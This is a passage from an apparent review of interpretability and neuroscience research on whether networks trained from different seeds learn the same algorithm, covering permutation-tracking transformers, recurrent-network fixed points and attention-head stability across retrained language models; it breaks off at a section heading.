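*Parity*, which the sign representation records, is whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Moving the first of three cards to the end takes two swaps, so it is an even move. Parity is easier to track than the full order because it depends only on how many odd moves there are, not when they occur. Knowing the parity also rules out half the possible orders. Starting from ABC, an odd number of swaps must leave the cards in the order BAC, ACB or CBA.

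The models read the moves from left to right and had to give the order of the objects after each move. Li, Guo and Andreas chose this task because many problems that involve a changing state, such as evaluating logical formulas, reduce to tracking permutations of five or more objects.

### Four possible algorithms

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, each with its own activations for every position in the sequence. Li, Guo and Andreas considered four ways a transformer could track permutations within those layers.

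The *sequential* algorithm applies the moves one at a time, as a person would, using one layer per move. Each position needs the order computed at the previous position, so a model with 12 layers could follow only about 12 moves.

The *parallel* algorithm needs the same number of layers however long the sequence is. Such an algorithm exists for three objects, where the problem reduces to tracking parity and a count modulo 3. For five objects, Li, Guo and Andreas expect the number of layers needed to grow with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

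The *associative* algorithm merges neighbouring moves. In the example, moves 1 and 2 together move the first card to the end, and moves 3 and 4 together swap places 2 and 3. Applying these two merged moves to A B C gives B C A and then B A C, the correct answer. Each layer doubles the number of moves merged, so seven layers are enough for 100 moves. Most of the intermediate results are merged moves rather than orders the cards were actually in.

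The *parity-associative* algorithm first computes the parity in parallel in a few early layers. It then merges moves to find which of the orders with that parity is correct. In the example, five swaps make the parity odd, which leaves three possible orders for the second stage to choose among.

### What each algorithm should leave behind

Li, Guo and Andreas worked out what two kinds of test should show for each algorithm. They trained linear probes to read the current order, or only its parity, from the activations in each layer. They also used a form of activation patching called *prefix patching*, which works as follows:

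1. Take a sequence of moves and change the first move, so that the final order changes.
2. Run the model on the changed sequence, but in one layer replace the activations at every position from the start up to position t with those from the original sequence.
3. Measure how far the model's answer moves back towards the original one.

If replacing a short prefix restores the original answer, the effect of the first move has not yet spread far along the sequence. In the associative algorithm, for example, the third layer has combined the first eight moves at position 8, so the replacement must extend at least to position 8.

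| Algorithm | Prefix needed to restore the answer | Positions where a probe can read the order | Positions where a probe can read parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One position longer with each layer | Increase steadily with depth | Increase with the order, or parity stays unreadable |
| Parallel | Very short at first, then the whole sequence | All, after a fixed layer | All, after a fixed layer |
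| Associative | Twice as long with each layer | Double with each layer | Increase with the order, or parity stays unreadable |
| Parity-associative | Twice as long with each layer, but restores only part of the answer once parity is known | Double with each layer | All, after a fixed early layer |

Restoration is only partial in the last row because the parity has already reached the end of the sequence. If the original and changed sequences have the same parity, a long enough prefix brings back the original answer. If their parities differ, the prefix brings back the rest of the information but leaves the wrong parity in place.

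### Two of the four appear

Li, Guo and Andreas generated a million sequences of 100 permutations for three objects and for five, and used 90% of them for training. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes, some pretrained on ordinary text and others starting from random weights. They used up to 12 different orders of the training data.

The models showed either the associative or the parity-associative signature, and none showed the sequential or the parallel one. Patching and probes always gave the same result for a given model. As further evidence, some attention heads in the early layers of parity-associative models focused on the odd moves. In one such model, the strongest of these heads favoured odd moves at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3% for the strongest head in an associative model.

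Li, Guo and Andreas stress that these signatures are necessary but not sufficient for the algorithms. A model without the sequential signature is not using the sequential algorithm, but a model with the associative signature might be doing something else that gives the same results on both tests. The evidence that the models don't use the two missing algorithms is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do use the other two.

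The parity-associative algorithm is also only partly specified, because its description doesn't say how the model combines the information that parity leaves out. Li, Guo and Andreas suspect that this step relies on fragile shortcuts or memorisation. For three objects, the activations for the six possible orders formed a triangular prism, with the even orders at one end and the odd orders at the other. Each long edge joined an even order to an odd one, but the pairs differed between models, possibly because different models build permutations from different basic moves. A more detailed description might therefore distinguish several algorithms within this group.

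### Identifying the algorithm from its answers

Carried out perfectly, both algorithms give the right answer to every sequence. Real models make mistakes on long sequences, however, and the mistakes differ.

Li, Guo and Andreas recorded the sequence length at which a model's accuracy fell below 98%, both for the full order and for its parity. In associative models, the two lengths were the same. In parity-associative models, parity stayed accurate on longer sequences than the full order did, so many of the wrong answers still had the right parity. Associative models also tended to handle longer sequences than parity-associative models.

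The same difference appeared during training. Associative models improved on order and parity together, while parity-associative models first learned to get parity right over all 100 moves and only then learned order. Because this pattern appeared early, Li, Guo and Andreas could classify later runs by their answers after 10,000 training steps, without looking at activations.

The length of the test sequences can determine whether a test distinguishes the two algorithms. In one experiment, researchers trained five GPT-2 models on sequences of 10 moves, then 25, 50 and finally 100. After the 25-move stage, all five were perfect on sequences of that length, but the two that learned the associative algorithm could also handle 50 moves, while the three that learned the parity-associative algorithm could not.

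Zhang and Li found that a failing model's accuracy can reveal what the model tracks. They trained transformers from scratch on several groups, including the permutations of four objects. After five million updates, one of these transformers reliably gave the exact order for only the first nine moves. Beyond the sixteenth move, it got the parity right 99.67% of the time. When its parity was correct, its order was correct 8.28% of the time, close to the 8.33% expected from guessing among the 12 orders, out of 24, that have that parity.

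Beyond the point where exact tracking stopped, shuffling the earlier moves changed the outputs very little in 28 runs across seven groups. Shuffling would have changed the answers of a model that still tracked the full order, but it doesn't change parity.

An accuracy figure alone can be a coincidence, so Zhang and Li also checked which wrong answers the networks gave. One recurrent network learning to permute five objects went through a stage in which it placed one object correctly and guessed among the 24 arrangements of the others. It later learned to track the full order, with no observed stage of tracking parity alone. Other recurrent runs did go through a parity stage, so runs that solve the same task can go through different stages first.

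### What decides which algorithm a run learns

In Li, Guo and Andreas's experiments, the algorithm a model learned depended mostly on its architecture and starting weights, and little on its size. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the two algorithms, whether or not they had already been trained on text. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they had been trained on text, and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. The two families differ in several ways, including how they represent position, and the experiments don't show which difference is responsible.

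Training on an intermediate task could change which algorithm a model learned. Models that first learned to predict only the parity went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm, including pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended to learn the associative one. Li, Guo and Andreas also generated documents in which the permutations served as words and some words were more common in certain topics. Models trained from scratch to predict the next word in these documents always learned the associative algorithm afterwards. The reason is unclear, since that task doesn't involve combining permutations. Intermediate training on predicting random permutations made no difference, which suggests that the effect does not come from extra training alone.

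These results make it risky to generalise from a single GPT-2 model. A researcher who trained only one could describe it correctly and still be wrong about half of the models trained the same way.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour elsewhere

Earlier work had found large differences between runs with nearly equal test scores. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

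On ordinary test sentences, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This leads to the wrong answer that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs of this kind, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

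Every copy scored at least 93% on pairs where the word-overlap shortcut gave the right answer, and no copy scored above 4% on pairs with a passive first sentence, where the shortcut fails. Tests using only these pairs would have shown little difference between the copies. Even the subject–object swaps don't show that the best copies had learned grammar, since guessing would score 50%.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later result by Juneja and colleagues, who compared the weights of the same 100 copies. The copies that did relatively well on word-overlap sentences and those that failed were in separate basins, which are regions of low error with higher error between them. This suggests the two groups found different solutions, but it doesn't identify the steps either group used.

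In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject sequences of parentheses. The researchers knew in advance that two rules fitted the training data equally well. One accepts a sequence if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also requires the parentheses to nest properly. Some networks used a third rule on unfamiliar sequences, accepting any that began with an opening parenthesis.

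| Sequence | In the training data? | Equal numbers | Proper nesting | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | yes | accept | accept | accept |
| `((()` | yes | reject | reject | accept |
| `())(` | no | accept | reject | accept |
| `)()(` | no | accept | reject | reject |

All 270 networks scored at least 99% on sequences like those in training. On sequences with equal numbers but improper nesting, 66 networks accepted everything, as they should under the equal-numbers rule, and 28 rejected at least 90%. Only 53% of the networks settled at a rejection rate below 20% or above 80%, although Li, Kaufmann and colleagues describe rule-following as all or nothing. Many of the others followed neither intended rule consistently. Depth and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) strongly affected the rejection rate, but even with both fixed, changing only the starting weights or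 only the data order could shift it by more than 90 percentage points.

A network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs may not reveal how it handles familiar ones. Eighteen networks followed the first-symbol rule on the unfamiliar sequences. On familiar sequences, the rule would score only about 75%, but these networks were almost perfect, so they must have used something else there. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the rule survives from early training and that the networks suppress it only on familiar inputs.

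### Predicting the rule from attention

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues also tried to predict each network's rule from its activations on familiar sequences alone. They looked for attention heads that distinguished positions where more parentheses had closed than opened, which breaks the nesting. Among networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the improperly nested sequences, and 68% of those that rejected most of these sequences had such a head.

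Depth and weight decay predicted the rule even better for new runs with familiar settings, but did little better than chance for settings the predictor had not seen. The attention heads remained useful for those unseen settings, so they carried information about individual runs that the training settings did not provide.

These heads did not always help networks apply the nesting rule. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues forced all attention to spread evenly over earlier positions. This weakened the nesting rule in networks whose heads consistently attended to nesting errors. But it strengthened the rule in networks with a more common type of head, which switched its focus depending on the last symbol. The attention pattern of this second type therefore interfered with the nesting rule, even though the presence of such heads predicted that a network would use the rule.

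Attention was less informative on a second task, turning English statements into questions. The 79 networks had the same architecture and differed essentially only in their random seeds. The training sentences were consistent with moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the main-clause rule moves "does", while the first-auxiliary rule moves "doesn't". An attention head that focused on the main auxiliary predicted the main-clause rule with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. But these figures imply that about 67% of all the networks followed that rule, so finding such a head raised the probability that a network followed it only to 76%. Disabling the heads had almost no effect.

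Biderman and colleagues cite research linking clusters of generalisation behaviour to different internal mechanisms. Results from the parentheses networks support a link, but it is not one-to-one, because networks that follow the same rule can have different kinds of attention head, or none that the researchers could detect.

### Differences that appear only after more training

Models trained on the same task can also differ in what they are able to learn next. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers from different seeds on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements identified cities by code number and didn't include their coordinates. The models' final losses fell within 5% of each other.

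Yang and Park then trained each model on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The typical model scored 89% on unseen examples of this kind. On examples that mixed the two regions, the models' best scores ranged from 7% to 50%. The models that failed had learned the original examples just as well as the others.

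Training a model to imitate a better model's outputs did not transfer the ability to generalise. Yang and Park trained two poor models to imitate the outputs of one of the best on the original statements, and the poor models' scores on mixed examples stayed at about 7%. Training them to match the better model's activations in one layer raised the scores to 28% and 27%. This shows that two models can agree closely on familiar inputs while differing internally in ways that affect later learning. It is not clear evidence of different algorithms, because all the models may follow similar steps with better or worse internal maps of the cities.

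### Choosing inputs that separate the candidates

Whether a model's answers can identify its algorithm depends on how the candidate algorithms differ. The parentheses rules are different functions that agree on the training data, so a test can separate them if each pair disagrees on at least one test input. Sequences like `())(` separate the nesting rule from the other two, but the equal-numbers and first-symbol rules both accept them. Adding sequences like `)()(` separates those two.

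Researchers also have to break the results down by type of input. The first-symbol rule rejected about 55% of the unfamiliar sequences because that share began with a closing parenthesis. A researcher who saw only the average might have concluded that these networks had half-learned the nesting rule.

Perfect versions of the associative and parity-associative algorithms give the same output for every input. To tell from behaviour which one a real model uses, researchers have to test it on sequences longer than it can handle and record which properties of the correct answer its wrong answers share, much as Hayes-Roth's argument about mental images relied on errors. If the model makes no errors on any sequence they can test, they have to look at its activations instead.

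Either kind of test can distinguish only between algorithms that researchers have thought of. It also shows what a model does on the test inputs, which may differ from what it does on familiar ones, as it did for the first-symbol networks. Gradually increasing sequence length reduces this risk because it shows where the behaviour begins to change. The parentheses task has no similar intermediate steps, since a sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses is either correctly nested or not.

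Nobody has a complete list of candidate algorithms for ordinary language, but studying a model's internals can suggest which ones to test. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined how pretrained models keep track of objects that people put into boxes, take out or move between them. These models gathered the relevant information in parallel once the text reached a query about a particular box, rather than building up the result over successive layers as the permutation models did.

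Tang and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the text names the objects, so the model can retrieve a name instead of updating a state. They also found that the models handled removal by attaching a tag that suppressed the object's name in general, rather than deleting it from one box. From this they predicted that the models would fail on new kinds of input, and behavioural tests confirmed it.

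## Populations of recurrent networks trained on laboratory tasks

Neuroscientists often train an animal on a simple task, such as comparing two stimuli presented a few seconds apart, and record from its neurons as it performs the task. The recordings cover only part of the brain and rarely reveal how the animal solves the task. Many researchers therefore train an artificial network on the same task, where they can record every activation and change any connection. If the network's activity resembles the animal's, they can treat the network's mechanism as a hypothesis about the brain.

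They usually use a *recurrent neural network*, which feeds its activations at each time step back into the next. These activations make up the network's *state*, h. If x is the current input, the network repeatedly applies one rule:

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ).

A single trained network provides only one hypothesis about how a task is solved, and another run might solve it differently. Biology gives good reason to expect this. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally used the term *degeneracy* for the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function. Eve Marder and Adam Taylor argued for building many models of a neural circuit, because circuits with different properties can produce similar activity. In neural networks, the term means that many internally different solutions perform equally well. Several groups have trained large populations of recurrent networks on the same task to measure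 this degeneracy.

### Fixed points, cycles and the paths between them

A *fixed point* is a state that the network stays in while the input remains constant. Consider a network with one neuron that has to remember whether the last pulse it received was +1 or −1:

hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + 3xₜ).

Between pulses, x is 0 and there are three fixed points, at about −0.96, 0 and 0.96. The outer two are stable because each step shrinks a small displacement from them to about 17% of its previous size. The one at 0 is unstable because each step doubles a small displacement from it. A pulse of −1 moves the state from 0.96 to −0.80, and it then settles at −0.96. The network stores its memory in the two stable fixed points.

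In larger networks, researchers search for fixed points numerically, using a method that David Sussillo and Omri Barak introduced. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) summarises it:

1. Search for states that minimise q(h) = ½‖F(h, x) − h‖², which is zero at a fixed point. Researchers usually also accept *slow points*, where the state barely moves during a trial.
2. At each one, calculate how a small change in each activation would affect every activation at the next step. The table of these effects is the Jacobian matrix.
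3. Find the matrix's eigenvalues, which describe what happens to small displacements. They shrink if an eigenvalue's magnitude is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. A complex eigenvalue means that they also rotate.

A row of fixed points forms a *line attractor*, which can store a continuous quantity such as a running total. A *limit cycle* is a closed loop that the state follows repeatedly, and it can produce a rhythm. These objects and the paths between them describe the network's algorithm much as a flow chart would. Rotating or smoothly bending the activation space moves the fixed points but doesn't change how many there are, which are stable or which paths connect them.

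### Shared structure or several mechanisms?

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. They used 30 seeds for each of 96 designs, which varied in architecture, activation function, size and weight penalty. They compared the networks' representations using SVCCA, which measures how well a linear transformation can align the main directions of two networks' activations. By this measure, networks clustered by architecture and activation function. Trained networks with different activation functions could be less similar to each other than to untrained networks.

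The fixed points were much more consistent. In one task, the three-bit flip-flop, the network continuously reports the last pulse on each of three channels. A representative network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three bits, arranged like the corners of a cube. Unstable points between them guided the network's state from one corner to another. Three separate copies of the one-neuron memory would produce the same kind of structure, with eight stable points at the corners and 19 unstable points on the edges, on the faces and in the centre.

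Maheswaranathan and colleagues started each network near each of its fixed points 100 times, recorded where the state went, and compared the resulting transition probabilities. These were very similar across architectures. But the comparison required networks to have equal numbers of fixed points, so the researchers discarded those with an unusual number. They discarded fewer than 10% of the networks, but these were the ones most likely to have a different structure.

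Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In one of their tasks, interval reproduction, a network receives a "ready" pulse and then a "set" pulse, and has to produce its own pulse after waiting for the same interval again. Two of their networks did this in different ways:

- In one, the ready pulse started the state along a path that ended in the output pulse. The set pulse moved it back to an earlier point on the same path. If the set pulse came too late, the network responded before receiving it.
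- The other used separate regions of activation space for the two waits, and timed the first on a nearly circular path. During longer waits, the state went round a limit cycle. Such a network can't distinguish a wait from the same wait plus a full lap.

Turner and colleagues tested each network on inputs outside the training range and reduced its dynamics to a small graph of states and transitions. Four graphs described 93% of the 400 networks trained on interval reproduction.

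| | Maheswaranathan and colleagues | Turner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Three-bit flip-flop; producing a sine wave of a given frequency; adding up whichever of two noisy signals a cue selects | Reproducing an interval; comparing two intervals; comparing the strengths of two pulses after a delay |
| Networks per task | 2,880, of 96 designs | 400, all with the simplest recurrent architecture and 20 to 50 neurons |
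| Measures of difference | SVCCA for representations; fixed points and transitions for dynamics | Activity on familiar inputs; responses to unfamiliar inputs; graphs of the dynamics |
| Main finding | Different representations, mostly shared dynamics | A few distinct types of dynamics |

The number of types depends partly on the level of description. The two most common types for interval reproduction had similar activity during the trained intervals and differed only after the output pulse. If we describe only what the networks do during the trained task, the two types may count as one algorithm.

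### How the task affects the number of solutions

Turner and colleagues attribute the conflict to their choice of tasks and their use of unfamiliar inputs. They also tested networks on the task of adding up a selected signal, and found that responses to unfamiliar inputs differed only in degree. They suggest that such tasks leave the network less freedom because it must give an informative output at every moment. Their own three tasks require one only at the end, so the network can store information in any form until then.

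Even very small networks can solve a task in several ways if the task specifies only how a trial ends. Turner and colleagues trained 10,000 two-neuron networks to move from the state (1, 0) to (0, 1) in ten units of time. Some networks created a stable fixed point near the target, and others created a limit cycle. In a third group, activity passed through the target and then gradually faded to zero. Some solutions were isolated from the others in weight space, so the starting weights largely determined which solution a network reached.

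*Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (2021) also identified four mechanisms for short-term memory in networks trained on one task: a fixed point, a slow path towards a fixed point, a limit cycle, and a combination of a fixed point and a limit cycle. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) found that the learning rate, or a minor change to the task such as adding a period after the response, could affect whether a network used slow points or a limit cycle. These later studies show that networks trained on the same task do not always converge to equivalent dynamics, although *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* cites the 2019 results as showing that they do.

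### Switching rhythms in several ways

A single network can also combine several mechanisms. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks of 100 neurons to switch between four rhythms in response to brief pulses. The rhythms were theta, alpha, beta and gamma, from slowest to fastest, and covered 4 to 50 Hz. Training rewarded only the right frequencies in the neurons' average output, so the networks could produce them by any mechanism.

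The networks switched rhythm by changing which neurons oscillated most strongly, by shifting the average activity of the whole network, or by changing the relative timing of the neurons so that oscillations at one frequency cancelled in the average while those at another added up.

Fixed-point analysis showed how the shift in average activity changed the oscillation frequency in one network that used largely the same neurons for beta and gamma. The network had a fixed point near its average activity during beta, with a complex eigenvalue of magnitude 1.008. Each one-millisecond step therefore enlarged a small displacement by 0.8% and rotated it by about 10°, which corresponds to 27.7 Hz. Another fixed point, near the average activity during gamma, had an unstable rotation at 34.4 Hz. When the researchers ran the network without any input, it oscillated at 26.6 Hz from the beta average and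 32.0 Hz from the gamma average, close to the predicted frequencies.

The 20 runs differed in how they combined these mechanisms. The correlation between neurons' oscillation strengths in beta and in gamma ranged from 0.46 to 0.92, so some networks used the same neurons for both rhythms much more than others did. In all 20, however, the fast rhythms depended mainly on the neurons that responded fastest. When Yamaguti and Nakamura held the fastest 10% of neurons at their average activity, the median network lost essentially all its beta and gamma power. Doing the same to the slowest 10% left 79% of the beta power and 96% of the gamma power.

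### What makes runs more or less alike

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied what controls the amount of variation. They trained 3,400 networks, 50 under each of 68 conditions. The four tasks were the flip-flop, comparing two pulses after a delay, producing sine waves, and tracking a position from speed and direction. All networks trained on a task stopped at about the same error. The researchers then measured variation at three levels:

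- **Behaviour:** the standard deviation of the networks' errors when the trial, or the delay within it, was twice as long as in training.
- **Dynamics:** the average distance between networks by a method called dynamical similarity analysis. It fits a matrix A to each network that predicts the next state from recent ones. The distance between two networks is the smallest value of ‖A₁ − CA₂C⁻¹‖ over all rotations and reflections C.
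- **Weights:** the average distance between the networks' recurrent weight matrices, after reordering the neurons to match as well as possible.

The baseline for the dynamics was the distance between two samples of activity from the same network. This was about a tenth of the distance between networks, so sampling noise explains little of the measured variation between runs.

| Factor increased | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
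|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Network size | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Regularisation | more alike | more alike | more alike |

*Feature learning* is how much training changes a network's internal features. In "lazy" learning, they change little, and the network relies mostly on the random features it started with. *Regularisation* here means a penalty that pushes weights towards zero or favours a simpler weight matrix.

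Increasing either of the first two factors makes the networks' dynamics more alike and their weights less alike. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins had predicted that harder tasks would leave fewer workable solutions, which fits the results for dynamics. But random features are less adequate for a harder task, so the weights have to move further from their different starting points. Huang and colleagues confirmed that harder tasks caused more feature learning. When they increased feature learning directly and kept the task the same, the dynamics again became more alike and the weights less alike.

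The measure of weights corrects for the order of the neurons but not for the sign reversals that leave a tanh network's output unchanged, so two equivalent networks may appear far apart.

The result for network size also has an exception. Larger networks tend to learn more lazily, so Huang and colleagues adjusted training to keep feature learning roughly constant. Without this adjustment, the widest networks trained on the flip-flop task learned more lazily and their dynamics became less alike.

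More feature learning also made behaviour on longer trials less consistent, even though it made the dynamics on ordinary trials more alike. Networks with similar dynamics on familiar inputs can therefore still behave differently on unfamiliar ones. In a later article with the same title, Huang and Rajan (2026) suggest that networks with more feature learning fit the training task too closely.

None of these measures shows how many algorithms the networks learned. The average distance between networks could fall because one of two mechanisms became rarer, or because networks sharing a mechanism became more alike. Huang and colleagues leave tasks with several qualitatively different solutions to future work. They found that SVCCA distances did not consistently follow the pattern they found for dynamics.

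Huang and Rajan recommend larger networks, regularisation or harder tasks to researchers who want to find a common mechanism. But these choices can cause networks to share a mechanism, as well as help researchers find one the networks already share.

### Agreement that comes from training

Standard training tends to favour solutions with a few simple structures, such as fixed points. This is called *simplicity bias*. *KPFlow* (2025) notes that networks also reuse these structures when they learn several tasks. The bias can be so strong that every run reaches essentially the same solution, an outcome researchers call *dynamic collapse*.

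Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, showed that a task can have other solutions even when ordinary training runs all reach the same one. They studied three tasks: the flip-flop, adding up whichever of two signals is selected, and remembering an angle. For each task, they trained 40 ordinary networks, with ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. The networks consistently found the standard solutions, which were a cube of fixed points for the flip-flop, a line attractor for each of the two signals, and a ring of fixed points for the angles.

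They then forced new networks to differ:

1. Train a reference network in the ordinary way.
2. Train a second network on the same task, but add a penalty that grows with how well a linear map can predict the reference network's activity from the new network's.
3. Train a third network with penalties for resembling either of the first two.

The penalty ignores the part of the activity that directly produces the output, because any two successful networks must have that in common. It measures how well the new network's activity predicts the reference network's. If it measured the reverse, the new network could lower the penalty by keeping the old solution and adding a lot of irrelevant activity. Adding such activity doesn't help when the new network is the predictor, because the old solution can still predict the reference.

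The method produced two alternatives for each task, and these relied on oscillations instead of stable fixed points. In one flip-flop network, none of the eight memory states had a stable fixed point. In one network that remembered angles, the direction that encoded the angle rotated during the delay.

The alternatives usually performed slightly worse than the ordinary networks under training conditions. But some did better in difficult conditions, so the alternatives were not just worse versions of the standard solution. One, for example, remembered angles more accurately when the input was noisy and the delay was long.

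If networks trained from different seeds reach the same solution, the same training procedure will probably produce it again, but the task may still have other solutions. All 40 ordinary flip-flop networks could have a cube of stable fixed points even though the task doesn't require one.

A mathematical model shows how training can favour one solution over another. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a linear network that must reproduce a number after a delay. The solution with the smallest weights holds the number along one direction of activation space, with just enough feedback to stop it fading. Under certain assumptions, gradient descent from small starting weights finds a similar solution.

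Minimising activity instead of weights leads to a very different solution. The network passes the number through a chain of many directions and amplifies it shortly before it has to respond. With N neurons, the total activity cost cannot be less than τ/N, and a suitable chain comes within a factor of about π of this limit. The disadvantage is sensitivity to noise. If Eₓ is the activity cost and E_q measures how strongly noise affects the output, then

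Eₓ · E_q ≥ τ².

Reducing activity far enough therefore makes the network more sensitive to noise. Nonlinear networks showed a similar trade-off, and their stable fixed points disappeared once the penalty on activity was large enough relative to the penalty on weights.

This matters for neuroscience because neural activity uses energy, so brains may tend towards different solutions from those produced by standard training. Qian and Pehlevan trained networks to reproduce one aspect of recordings from the motor cortex of mice performing a memory task, then tested how well the networks predicted a later part of the trial. Networks trained with a strong preference for either small weights or low activity predicted it poorly. Those trained with noise and an intermediate balance between the two preferences matched the recordings best. Training more networks from different seeds under a strong preference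 for small weights would probably not have revealed this solution.

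## Language models retrained from different seeds

Two networks that learn modular addition can give the same answer to every question, but language models trained on ordinary text agree less fully because a sentence can usually continue in many ways. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and these probabilities vary from run to run. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured this variation with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. After an initial phase of uniform predictions, the runs became sharply more alike, then sharply less alike, and then, in all but the smaller models, slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster. Runs agreed sooner and more reliably on frequent tokens and function words than on rarer tokens and content words.

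Smith, Reddy and Schwab report a similar trend at a larger scale in *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, a 2026 presentation to the American Physical Society. They trained variants of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that differed only in starting weights, data order or data subset. The variants' output distributions differed but became more similar over training.

Models with nearly equal output probabilities can still have dissimilar representations, so other researchers have compared the internal components of retrained models.

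### Matching attention heads across runs

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and gathers information from them in proportion to the weights. The weights for each token add up to 1. The head's *attention pattern* for a text is the table of these weights, with one row per token.

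In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared attention patterns across about 1,200 small language models. The smaller models had 2, 4 or 8 layers, with 8 or 16 heads per layer. Half of these smaller designs had only attention layers, and the rest also had layers of ordinary neurons. The largest design was the size of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads. They trained each design with two optimisers (rules for updating the weights), Adam and AdamW, which gave 26 combinations. They used 50 seeds per combination for the smaller models and 5 for the largest.

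The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the researchers had to find each head's closest counterpart in the other runs. They scored a head in one run, the anchor, as follows:

1. Give the anchor model and a second model the same prompt. Flatten the attention patterns of the anchor head and one head in the same layer of the second model into two lists of numbers, and calculate the cosine similarity of the lists.
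2. Average this similarity over a fixed set of prompts.
3. Do the same for every other head in that layer of the second model, and keep the highest average.
4. Repeat with all the other runs and average the results.

If Aᵢ(p) is the anchor head's pattern on prompt p, and Bⱼ(p) is the pattern of head j in another run, the stability of head i is

Sᵢ = average over runs of [ maxⱼ of the average over prompts of cos(Aᵢ(p), Bⱼ(p)) ].

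A score of 1 means that every other run has a head in the same layer with the same attention pattern. Lower scores are harder to interpret because quite different heads can have similar patterns on short prompts. Suppose one head always attends to the previous token and another to the first token. On a prompt of three tokens, their patterns differ only in the third row, because the first token can attend only to itself and the second token's previous token is the first token. Their similarity is therefore 2/3. On a prompt of n tokens it is 2/n, or 0.04 for 50 tokens.

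Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute the fall to more varied interactions between tokens in longer prompts, but part of it probably comes from this arithmetic. Comparing scores between layers or models on the same prompts is therefore more informative than looking at a score's absolute level.

The matching also doesn't have to be one to one. If the anchor has three heads that attend to the previous token and another run has only one, all three can match that one head and receive high scores.

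### Less stable in the middle layers

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again in the last layers. Across the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. The 12-layer models were also trained on a different, larger set of text, so only the comparison between the 2-, 4- and 8-layer models isolates the effect of depth.

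Bali and colleagues tested whether some heads seem unstable only because their counterparts are in a different layer. They compared each head with every head in the other model. Scores rose only slightly, and most heads' best matches were still in the same layer or close to it. Matches for heads in the middle layers were spread more widely across neighbouring layers.

Heads in the middle layers also differed most from other heads in their own layer, which may explain part of the dip. When all the heads in a layer have similar patterns, almost any of them will be a good match, whereas a specialised head matches only its counterpart. High scores in the first and last layers may therefore partly reflect how easy it is to find a match there.

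Layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. Switching from Adam to AdamW, which uses weight decay to keep weights small, raised stability in all the attention-only models and in the 8- and 12-layer models with ordinary neurons, but made little difference in shallower models with ordinary neurons. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that regularisation makes recurrent networks more alike. The switch barely changed how well the models predicted text, so models that perform almost equally well can differ in how many of their heads reappear in the next run.

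Bali and colleagues also disabled heads one at a time and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. In deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more than others in the same layer. The researchers suggest that the components most important for performance may be the hardest to reproduce. The evidence for this is weak because the correlations within layers were small and noisy.

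The *residual stream*, the running total of activations that each layer reads from and adds to, varied less between runs than the heads did. This is plausible because different sets of heads can add up to a similar total. However, the size of the contrast is uncertain because Bali and colleagues used a different measure for the residual stream, centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA calculates how similar the activations for different inputs are within each model, then compares those similarities between models. Rotating a model's activations doesn't change the CKA score.

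### What a matching pattern says about the algorithm

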